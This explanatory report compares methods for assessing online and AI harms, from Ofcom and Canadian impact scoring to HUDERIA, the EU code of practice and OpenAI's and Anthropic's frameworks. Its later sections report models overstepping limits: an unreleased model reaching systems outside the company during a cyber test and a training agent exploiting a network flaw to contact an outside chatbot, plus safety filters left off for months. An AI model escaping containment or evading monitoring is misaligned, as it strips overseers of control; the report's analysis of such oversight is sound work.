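The reader would also need to know how much of the harm each control can reach, and how often it works on that part. Suppose people try to upload 100,000 abuse images a month. A *hash-matching* tool compares each image's digital fingerprint with a list of known abuse images. If 80% of the images are on the list and the tool stops 99% of those, it blocks 79,200 and lets through 20,800. Of the images it lets through, 20,000 are new ones that it cannot recognise. Raising its success rate from 99% to 99.9% would stop only another 720, so the company would do better to look for a control that can detect new images.

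The risk that remains after combining two controls depends on whether they miss the same cases. If two tools each catch 90% of abuse images and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If both miss the same images, for example because they rely on the same list, together they still miss 10%. A company that multiplies the two failure rates in the second case could understate its residual risk by a factor of ten.

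Finally, a reader would need to know how many people still encounter or suffer from the abuse, and what number Meta accepts as tier 2, because even a large percentage reduction can leave many victims.

Ofcom asks for a single risk level for each harm, with no separate inherent grade. That level takes into account only the controls that exist at the time, so a filter promised for next June doesn't change this year's level. Ofcom uses "residual risk" at a later stage, for the risk that remains after the provider has put its chosen measures in place.

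Under this rule, nobody has to imagine the service without its controls, and attention stays on the danger users face now. But unlike Meta's two ratings, the grade doesn't show how much depends on the controls. A reader would have to look for that in the provider's written record.

### Written rules and safety tools

A rule lowers risk only to the extent that people follow it or the company enforces it, yet companies often offer their rules as evidence that they control a risk. Meta's rules set a minimum age of 13 for Facebook and Instagram. But after an investigation of nearly two years, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had no effective measures to keep younger children out, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta breaches EU law by failing to keep children off Facebook*.

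The same is true of safety tools that users have to switch on. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared the EU risk assessments of Meta and TikTok with internal documents that emerged in US lawsuits over harm to minors. TikTok's 2025 assessment lists screen-time tools among its measures against excessive use, with few details about whether they work. The court documents contain figures for how many people used each tool between January 2024 and January 2025:

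| TikTok tool | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Daily limit reminders, on by default | 77–91% |
| Screen-time breaks | about 1.5% |
| Sleep reminders | 0.7–1.8% |

If a tool reaches 1.5% of users and halves the time they spend on the app, average use falls by only 0.75%. Even a widely used tool may achieve little. In TikTok's A/B tests, its screen-time tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, according to an expert for the plaintiffs. Chapman and Steinberg report that TikTok's leadership was initially willing to accept a reduction of no more than 5%, partly because these users see advertisements. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent over 242 minutes a day on the app, so they would still spend about 230 minutes a day on it after a 5% cut.

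These documents should be read with some caution because most come from the plaintiffs' side, many concern only US users, and some are undated or older than the current safety features. The companies also say they have not yet had a full opportunity to present their own evidence. But the documents do establish that TikTok had measured who used its tools and what effect the tools had, which is the kind of evidence needed for a residual rating. Under Ofcom's guidance, such results would be core inputs for a company that already held them.

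### Removal counts

In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook removed 4.6 million pieces of content under its policy on child sexual exploitation, and its own systems found almost 96% of them before anyone reported them. Chapman and Steinberg ask whether 4.6 million is a lot or a little. That depends on the total amount of such content on Facebook, which these figures don't include. If Facebook missed another 100,000 pieces, it removed 98% of the total. If it missed 10 million, it removed 32%. The 96% figure would be the same in both cases, because it is a share of the content Facebook removed, not of all such content on the platform.

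Removal counts also don't show how many people saw the content before it was removed, or how much of it, such as harmless family photographs, broke no rules.

The same removal count can even support opposite ratings. A platform may cite its removals as evidence that its controls work and that its residual risk is therefore low. But Ofcom also treats moderation results as possible evidence that abuse images have been present on a service, which points to a higher grade. Facebook's figure covers more than images, but a service that found abuse images on anything like that scale would struggle to justify a low grade in the UK.

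### What appeals can show

In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints from users about its moderation decisions and reversed 247,357 (51%) of those decisions, according to Google figures that ECNL cites. This suggests that users who complain often have good reason, and that the appeals process corrects many mistakes. It is also a strong reason to examine how YouTube makes the original decisions.

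YouTube reversed 51% of the moderation decisions that people challenged, but the error rate across all its decisions could be much lower. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and someone who knowingly posted a scam may not bother. Suppose YouTube made 10 million decisions in that period (an invented figure). If every unchallenged decision was correct, the error rate is 2.5%. If unchallenged decisions were wrong as often as challenged ones, it is 51%, or more than 5 million decisions. The appeal figures are consistent with both rates.

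TikTok reported that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate, but it reinstated about 1.3 million pieces of content after more than 3 million complaints, or roughly 43%. ECNL criticises TikTok for not discussing this gap in its risk assessment, though it acknowledges that some of the original removals may not have been automated. Both figures could be right. If TikTok made 65 million automated decisions, 1.3 million mistakes would be 2% of them. But this would only work if nearly everyone whose post was wrongly removed had appealed, and many users probably don't appeal.

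A low reversal rate doesn't prove that moderation decisions are accurate either. X reduces the reach of some posts and labels them. Users appealed about 2% of these labels and X overturned 1% of the appeals, from which it concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. Out of 100,000 labelled posts, that would be 2,000 appeals and 20 reversals, and the other 98,000 labels would not have been reviewed again. A company that rejected every appeal would score 100% on this measure, so the result also depends on how willing X is to admit mistakes.

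Reversals are an imperfect measure of error even among the posts that users appeal. Instagram says that some restored posts were not removed by mistake, and that some mistaken removals don't lead to a restored post. Appeals against removals also can't reveal the harmful posts that a company failed to remove, because there was no removal to appeal.

A random sample of decisions would give a better answer. The company could take 1,000 posts it removed and 1,000 it left up, and have reviewers judge them without knowing the original decision. If they judged 50 of the removals wrong, the company would have a reasonable estimate of a 5% error rate for all its removals, including those nobody appealed. The sample of posts left up would be less informative about rare harms. If 0.03% of all the posts left up were illegal, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about three times out of four.

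## Assessing an AI system in its setting of use

A platform assesses one service whose users, posts and complaints it can study. The same AI system can be used in many settings, and a rating from one may be badly wrong in another. If an office uses AI to summarise documents for its weekly meeting and the summary leaves out a page, someone notices and opens the original. Veterans Affairs Canada uses an AI summariser on applications for disability benefits, where the missing page could be the medical record that proves an injury.

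To limit that danger, the department lets staff approve an application from the summary alone but requires them to read the whole file before refusing one. An omission might therefore delay a veteran's benefits, but it shouldn't by itself cause a refusal. If staff could also refuse applications from the summary alone, the same software with the same error rate would be far more dangerous.

A change of purpose can have a similar effect. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) gives the example of a face recognition system that confirms people's identity and is later used to pick out petty criminals at a concert. If the system fails to recognise someone at login, they can try again. At the concert, it scans everyone in the crowd, and a mistake could lead to the wrong person's arrest.

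An impact assessment covers an AI system together with its purpose, its users and the people it affects. Articles 9 and 27 of the EU AI Act and the standard ISO/IEC 42005 deal with such assessments. Under the Canadian government's method, departments calculate a score from a questionnaire. The Council of Europe's method instead guides a team towards a reasoned judgement.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

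Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department would not normally need an assessment for a program that summarises meeting notes, but it would need one if it used the same program on benefit claims.

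A department fills in the questionnaire when it starts designing the system and again before the system goes into production. It then publishes the final results, and reviews them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, works out the level in four steps:

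1. Add up the points from 65 questions about risk. This is the *raw impact score*, with a maximum of 169.
2. Add up the points from 41 questions about mitigation, such as consultations, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. The maximum is 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, deduct 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise, deduct nothing.
4. Divide the result by 169 and look up the level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

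The level determines some of the department's duties, including the type of peer review and how far humans must take part in decisions. Other duties, such as testing the system and giving people a way to challenge decisions, apply at every level.

A system gets either the full credit for mitigation or none. Suppose a system has a raw score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its score falls to about 81, or 48%, and it drops to Level II, where the duties are lighter. The credit changes the level only for systems not far above a boundary. In one completed assessment, a Public Services and Procurement Canada system had a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37, just enough for the credit on the 2024 scale. The deduction lowered the score to 46, but the system would have been in Level II either way.

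Under a less visible rule, departments that don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. A department that has never investigated a problem can therefore score lower than one that looked and found it. By contrast, Ofcom's guidance leans towards the higher risk level when the evidence is inconclusive.

### A tool that sorts benefit claims

Employment and Social Development Canada has to recalculate an employment insurance claim when new information arrives. Since 2013 this has produced about 300,000 tasks a year. The department trained a model on its own claims data to predict whether a recalculation would raise a benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change, so officers could concentrate on the rest. Staff check a random sample of the closed cases and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks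 about it.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show the points for every answer. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, and an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum scores for that version.

| Risk area | Maximum now | Maximum in 2024 | Benefits tool |
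|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 27 | 2 |
| System | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Decision | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Impact | 52 | 42 | 9 |
| Data | 55 | 44 | 18 |
| Total | 169 | 126 | 30 |

The tool had 29 of 46 mitigation points (63%), which was too few to receive credit. Its 30 risk points were 24% of the maximum, which made it Level I. The department did not need a peer review or a notice to claimants, and it could issue decisions without direct human involvement. It still had to publish a general explanation of how the system worked.

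More than half of the points came from the data. The department scored 4 points each for using personal information, combining several sources and connecting the tool to other IT systems. It scored only 1 point for each of five kinds of impact, including impacts on rights and economic interests, because it rated all five as "little to no impact".

Its written reasons for those ratings are weak. The same two sentences, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, appear as the answer to six questions, including why the tool would hardly affect people's rights, equality or privacy. The department also stated both that the tool connects to other IT systems and that its information stays in a closed system with no connections to any other, which is hard to reconcile. None of this changed the score, because the points come from the boxes the department ticks.

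An earlier assessment by Employment and Social Development Canada casts further doubt on the result. The same official had assessed a very similar model, built to clear a backlog of older claims. It scored 27 points, three fewer than the later tool, but came out as Level II, with a peer review and a public notice. If the percentage bands were the same, the maximum score was then no more than about 108 points. The official also answered that the earlier project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added 3 points, but that the later one was not. With those 3 points, the later tool would have scored 33 out of 126, or 26%, and would have needed a peer review.

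The earlier assessment contains better evidence about harm. Its worst case was a person who was owed more money but whose claim the model marked as unchanged. The estimated loss was C$300 at the median and C$900 on average, which suggests that a few people would lose much more. The official also estimated that only about 10% of recalculations would change a benefit and that the model identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. If that means 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged really are unchanged, the department would be right about as often if it closed every claim without a model.

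Neither assessment included a question about how many people could lose money. Suppose the newer tool closes 200,000 cases a year, and the amount should have changed in a tenth of them, going up in half of those. At the earlier estimates, 10,000 people would lose a total of C$9 million a year. That loss may still be acceptable in return for faster service, but a department can't judge this from a score of 30.

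### What a study of visa applicants found

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared another completed assessment with applicants' accounts. Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications by complexity and to approve some applicants' eligibility automatically. Only officers can refuse an application, and the department doesn't show them the model's analysis. The assessment put the system in Level II but rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer.

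The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration and sorted them by topic with software. Three of the 42 topics, covering about 5% of the posts, were specifically about visitor visas. In these posts, people tried to work out why officers had refused applications, compared waiting times and asked when to apply. One woman wanted her parents with her for the birth of her child and feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later.

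The study can't show that the model caused any of these problems. Officers made the refusals, few of the posts were relevant, and people whose visas arrived promptly have less reason to write on Reddit. But it does identify a type of harm that the department's reasoning left out. The department justified its low rating partly on the grounds that the system automates only favourable decisions. Speeding up some applications can still affect everyone else's place in the queue, and a visa needed for a wedding is of little use if it arrives late. Das and colleagues argue that assessments should account for such waiting and uncertainty.

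Published assessments also cover only some of the government's AI. The Conversation counted 18 in 2024. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that the federal AI register of November 2025 lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. The gap does not prove that departments broke the rules, since 86% of the registered systems are for internal use and many may never be used in an administrative decision.

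### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA

HUDERIA is a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, that works on these three areas. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, wrote the original proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022). The Council's AI committee adopted the methodology in November 2024, and supporting resources followed in February 2026. HUDERIA has no legal force, and governments and companies can use all or part of it.

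HUDERIA has four elements. The Canadian benefits tool can illustrate them, though its department used only the national questionnaire.

In context-based risk analysis, the team first describes the system, its purpose and the people it could affect. It then looks for risk factors in three groups.

| Group | Examples of risk factors | In the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Application context | A high-impact sector or function; many people affected; long-lasting effects; a history of discrimination; children | Income support, with about 300,000 recalculations a year |
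| Design and development | A better alternative to AI; unproven techniques; unrepresentative data; outputs that are hard to explain; potential for repurposing | Accuracy that may be no better than closing every case |
| Deployment | Use of personal data; poorly trained staff; excessive trust in the output; closeness to the decision | Closed cases that no officer reads, apart from random checks |

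Next, the team maps these factors onto 17 areas of concern, such as privacy, equality and children, and makes an initial estimate of each impact. It can stop there if serious effects are unlikely. It also considers "zero questions", the Council of Europe's term for questions about whether to build the system at all. For the benefits tool, one would be whether a simple rule could sort the claims as well as a model.

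In the stakeholder engagement step, the team identifies who is most at risk and who has the least influence over the design. It considers how its members' backgrounds might limit what they notice, then sets goals for the consultation, chooses a method and carries it out. The Canadian department consulted only people inside the government. Under HUDERIA, a team might talk to former claimants, though the Council of Europe lets the team decide whether to run this step.

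**Risk and impact assessment.** The team works out how each harm could happen and grades its severity by the UN's criteria of scale, scope (which here includes how long the effects last) and remediability, which HUDERIA calls *reversibility*. It judges probability separately. It considers all of these for the worst-placed groups, since C$300 matters more to someone who is behind on rent.

HUDERIA differs most clearly from the Canadian form on reversibility. The department ticked "reversible", which is true in that it can recalculate a claim and pay the missing money. But a claimant has to enquire first, and people who never received a notice may not know there is anything to ask about. A team using HUDERIA would have good reason to grade the loss as harder to reverse than the department did.

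**Mitigation plan.** The Council of Europe ranks four responses: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore the people affected to their earlier position, and compensate them where nothing else works. The department could avoid some mistakes by having officers handle every case in which the model has low confidence. It could reduce others with larger random checks, and it could apologise and pay arrears to the people it had missed. The team also names who is responsible for each measure and plans when to repeat the assessment.

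The Council of Europe lets teams assess severity with a risk matrix, a numerical formula or written rules, and sets no grades, weights or thresholds. It suggests only that the method account for grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many and, for democracy and the rule of law, wide and lasting effects. When it published the combined guide in April 2026, it had also not yet released the detailed resources for stakeholder engagement.

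There is little evidence about how well HUDERIA works. *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments*, an article by the algorithm auditing firm BABL AI, mentions pilots that were to inform a revision in early 2026, but no numerical results appear to be public. The closest evidence comes from other tools. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) tested a draft impact assessment in 21 government agencies and planned to use the findings to revise it. CEPEJ, a Council of Europe body that works on the efficiency of courts, piloted a self-assessment for AI in the justice system. Several participants found that some questions suited only high-risk systems. All of the systems were already in use or being prepared for use, so the pilot couldn't show whether an assessment changes a design while it is still easy to change.

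### A calculated score or a reasoned judgement

A score seems more consistent, because two departments that give the same answers to the same version get the same level. But the two benefits assessments show that one official can answer the same question differently for similar tools. The Canadian government has written a guide to improve "the consistency and quality" of answers, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on the government's internal wiki. HUDERIA allows more variation, since two teams could agree on every fact and still combine them differently. Their levels would be hard to compare, like those of the platforms that designed their own scales under the Digital Services Act.

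A published scoring rule is also easier to game, because a department near a boundary can see how many points it needs to lose and which answers would lose them. It could earn the mitigation credit without consulting anyone, since consultations account for only 10 of the 77 points and the other 67 are more than enough. Departments earn many of the mitigation points for having a process, whatever its quality. A team that writes a judgement can also mislead, by describing a serious harm in soft language, and there is no total to reveal this. If the team publishes its reasons, outsiders can at least dispute them. Canadian departments have to publish their results, so anyone can find the six identical answers. The Council of Europe only suggests, in non-binding guidance, that teams publish their HUDERIA findings.

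Adding up points works least well for rights that a government should not trade away. On the current Canadian scale, a system with the worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions, and no points elsewhere, would score 52 out of 169 (31%), which is rated "moderate impact". A harmless system with the riskiest possible data would score 55. Real systems collect points in several areas, so neither case is likely, but low scores on data and technology can still offset severe effects on people. Even the highest level imposes stricter duties rather than a ban.

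HUDERIA lets a team conclude that a system is incompatible with human rights and should not go ahead, whatever its benefits. However, its zero questions also involve weighing benefits against risks, and the people doing the weighing may be the ones who want to build the system. A firmer safeguard would be to rate any system that severely affects a fundamental right at least Level III, regardless of its total. Ofcom's grooming table already works this way, because a service that meets the main conditions is normally high risk however well it does on everything else.

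## Assessing a general-purpose AI model

HUDERIA and the Canadian questionnaire both start from a system with a known purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. A biology student, a novelist and someone planning a poisoning can all use the same model. The developer therefore has to test the model itself and work out from the results what its most dangerous users could do with it, or what harm it could cause without anyone intending it.

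The worst of these harms are also rare. A platform can estimate how much hate its videos contain by sampling last month's uploads, but there have been no AI-assisted epidemics from which to estimate the risk of one. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, a report that Anthropic published in September 2026 describes several cases in which scientific researchers used its models in attempts to develop such weapons. These few cases aren't enough to estimate how often people try or what share of them would succeed.

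Testing a model can itself cause harm. During an internal cybersecurity test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into systems outside the company. OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An assessment just before launch would have come too late to prevent the intrusion.

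### The EU's code of practice, step by step

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the AI Act classes as having "systemic risk". Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, and their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for each developer to first write a standing framework for its assessments, then run lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full assessment before release.

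The full assessment begins by identifying risks. The developer considers what the model could do to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and selects the risks that could be systemic. Four go on the list whatever the developer thinks of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
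- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs

The developer looks for sources of these risks in the model's capabilities, its propensities, and the conditions in which people use it (the code calls these conditions "affordances" and other sources). The last column gives examples for biological weapons.

| Source of risk | What it covers | In the biological case |
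|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the model can do | Correcting a laboratory mistake; planning a project that takes months |
| Propensities | What the model tends to do | Accepting a false cover story; inventing facts; hiding its actions from its overseers |
| Conditions of use | What the model can reach, who can use it and how closely anyone watches | Access to laboratory equipment; millions of users; a download that lets anyone strip out the safeguards |

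As with Ofcom's risk factors for grooming, the combination of factors matters more than the number. A model with expert knowledge of viruses may be fairly safe if it reliably refuses dangerous requests and runs only on the developer's computers, but it is much more dangerous if people can download it. The same propensity can also increase one risk and reduce another. For example, a tendency to invent facts makes a model less reliable for medical advice, but also less useful to someone trying to cause harm.

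Next, the developer writes scenarios that connect these sources to a harm. In one, a person with basic training tries to produce a known pathogen, fails repeatedly, and describes each failure to the model until something works. Given this scenario, the developer needs to test how well the model helps with troubleshooting, rather than quiz it about viruses, since the person could look up those facts.

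The developer then gathers evidence. Some of it isn't specific to the model, such as past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. The rest comes from evaluating the model with question sets, practical tasks, attempts by specialists to get past its safeguards, and experiments that compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. Evaluators are supposed to draw out the model's full ability, using tools and effort similar to those a realistic attacker would use. Independent outside evaluators should normally take part, but the code makes exceptions, such as when a developer can't find anyone qualified. After release, the developer keeps monitoring how people use the model.

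The developer uses this information to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The code allows estimates in numbers, levels or words, so one signatory may use a probability distribution and another a risk matrix, which would make their results hard to compare.

To turn the estimate into a decision, the developer needs *tiers* written in advance. A tier is a measurable level of danger, defined mainly by what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level, so a developer whose model has passed the highest tier must add another. The developer explains which tiers are acceptable with which safeguards, and leaves a margin for errors in its tests.

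If every risk is acceptable, the developer can go ahead. Otherwise, the developer must add safeguards and assess the risks again, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a loop that continues until all the identified risks are acceptable. The developer explains its reasoning in a report to the EU's AI Office.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These deadlines suit a power cut better than a disease outbreak, because investigators could take months to trace an outbreak to a laboratory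 and longer to establish that the laboratory had used an AI model.

The main weakness is that the developer writes the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) raise a more basic objection to what is tested. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, they argue that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of single advanced models, while research on finance ties it to the connections between parts of a system. If hundreds of employers screen applicants with one mediocre model, its bias could shut the same people out of jobs at all of them, yet the model might be too weak to come under the chapter.

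By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to find its own way to show that it does. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

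### How developers' own frameworks work

Leading developers had frameworks of this kind before the code existed and have since adapted them to the new laws. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's own rules, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations in California and under the EU code.

In the second document, OpenAI defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would accept a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1 million chance of such an incident.

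Every signatory must assess four risks, and OpenAI has a firm set of tiers for only two of them, cyber offence and weapons, with three tiers each. It has also written three tiers for loss of control, but it calls most of them exploratory. It has no tiers in place for harmful manipulation, which it expects to deal with mostly by monitoring after release.

Before deployment, OpenAI runs quick tests as proxies for the real danger. A poor result can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but a good result doesn't prove that it has, so it prompts slower work such as testing by human experts. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a capability as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to use the model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. The Canadian rule does the opposite by giving unknown answers the lowest score.

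The tier determines which safeguards the model needs. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced the first Critical model. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release it with stronger safeguards, so reaching a threshold in this framework does not rule out release.

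Anthropic rewrote its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. At certain thresholds, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but Anthropic doesn't promise to do this alone. Some of these recommendations were promises in the earlier version. Anthropic reasons that catastrophic risk depends on the whole industry. As a result, crossing a threshold commits Anthropic to less than an outsider might assume. It still promises to keep a minimum standard of protection once a model reaches the policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

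### Two thresholds for biological weapons

The two companies draw similar lines for these weapons, but not identical ones.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tier 2: the model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Tier 3: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, with the right equipment, carries out the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human help |
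| Anthropic | CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | CB-2: the model could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons |

An AI system that ran an automated laboratory and produced a known, regulated pathogen would reach OpenAI's top tier, but it might not reach Anthropic's because the pathogen would not be new. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's updated wording covers only the replacement of scarce human expertise and leaves out other routes to a novel weapon.

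The companies also differ over what to compare a model with. OpenAI measures its Tier 2 against the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline like this prevents the common mistake of overlooking the total increase in danger because each new model seems only slightly more dangerous than the last.

Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities but to fall short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In November 2026 it reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which teams used the model on two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

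- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report, from this exercise or earlier ones, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model overestimated how new its ideas were, and cited research with only a superficial connection to the problem.

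If 16 hours is two working days, the graders believed the model made these teams about seven and a half times as fast. But CB-2 doesn't describe fast work on a plan that wouldn't succeed. The expert a weapons programme can't find is one who knows which plans are worth trying, and the model was weakest at judging that. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore reasonable on this evidence, and Mowshowitz agrees with it.

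It is hard to know what evidence would have led to the opposite conclusion. The estimated time saved had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, and Mowshowitz asks what higher figure would have met the threshold. Anthropic had defined the threshold in words in advance, but someone still had to decide whether 15 days and 3 out of 10 met it. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The results also depend on estimates and on participants' own impressions. MCNAIR's outside review of the previous model's assessment found that the judgement relied mostly on human testers, whose work is slow to repeat for every new model.

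### A randomised trial with novices

A much better experiment exists for the lower threshold. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked by hand in a laboratory on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know who had used AI.

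Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core tasks, or about four people and five people respectively. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but that gap fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

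The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, even though such models scored well on written biology tests. But it is weak evidence that the models gave no help, because success was so rare. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. The uncertainty range for the pooled result runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

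The trial also measured an average result, but the danger comes from exceptional people. A would-be attacker may be more persistent than a volunteer, work for a year instead of a summer, and have a friend with laboratory experience. The trial has no bearing on CB-2, because it included no experts. The models it used are also more than a year old. Anthropic's decision to treat Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 is therefore compatible with the trial, since the model is newer and the threshold depends on whether it *could* help meaningfully, not whether it helps the average beginner.

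A test of what people can do with a model also can't show whether its safeguards work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Their capabilities are identical, so the difference in residual risk comes entirely from the filters and the checks on applicants.

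Those filters can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers, which block dangerous biology requests, did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Anyone who counted the filters as a control on all traffic during that time would have been wrong, however accurate the filters were when they ran.

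### Safety cases

One response to this problem is to write out the whole argument for safety, so that somebody has to check each part. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. A safety case starts from a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each of these with evidence. It has to explain why the test results matter, which readers of a list of results would have to work out for themselves.

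OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Unlike the physics of a reactor, the behavior of AI models can change from one generation to the next.

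OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) set out the company's safeguards for a model during research, use by staff, and public release. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. A safety case would need a different argument at each stage. During research, the company could argue that the model can't hurt outsiders because it can't reach them. Once employees use the model with internet access, that argument no longer holds, and the company has to argue from how the model behaves and how closely the company monitors it.

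A simple case for the research stage might claim that a training run won't harm outsiders. Two smaller claims would support this, that the model can't reach the internet and that the company will stop it in time if it does. An incident on 20 September 2026 tested both. According to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an agent in training exploited a flaw in a network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the job.

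The first claim was false, and the second was true only if two and a half hours counts as "in time". OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have saved little time in September, because most of the delay came between the start of the human investigation and the stop. The system also now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, which is the more useful change.

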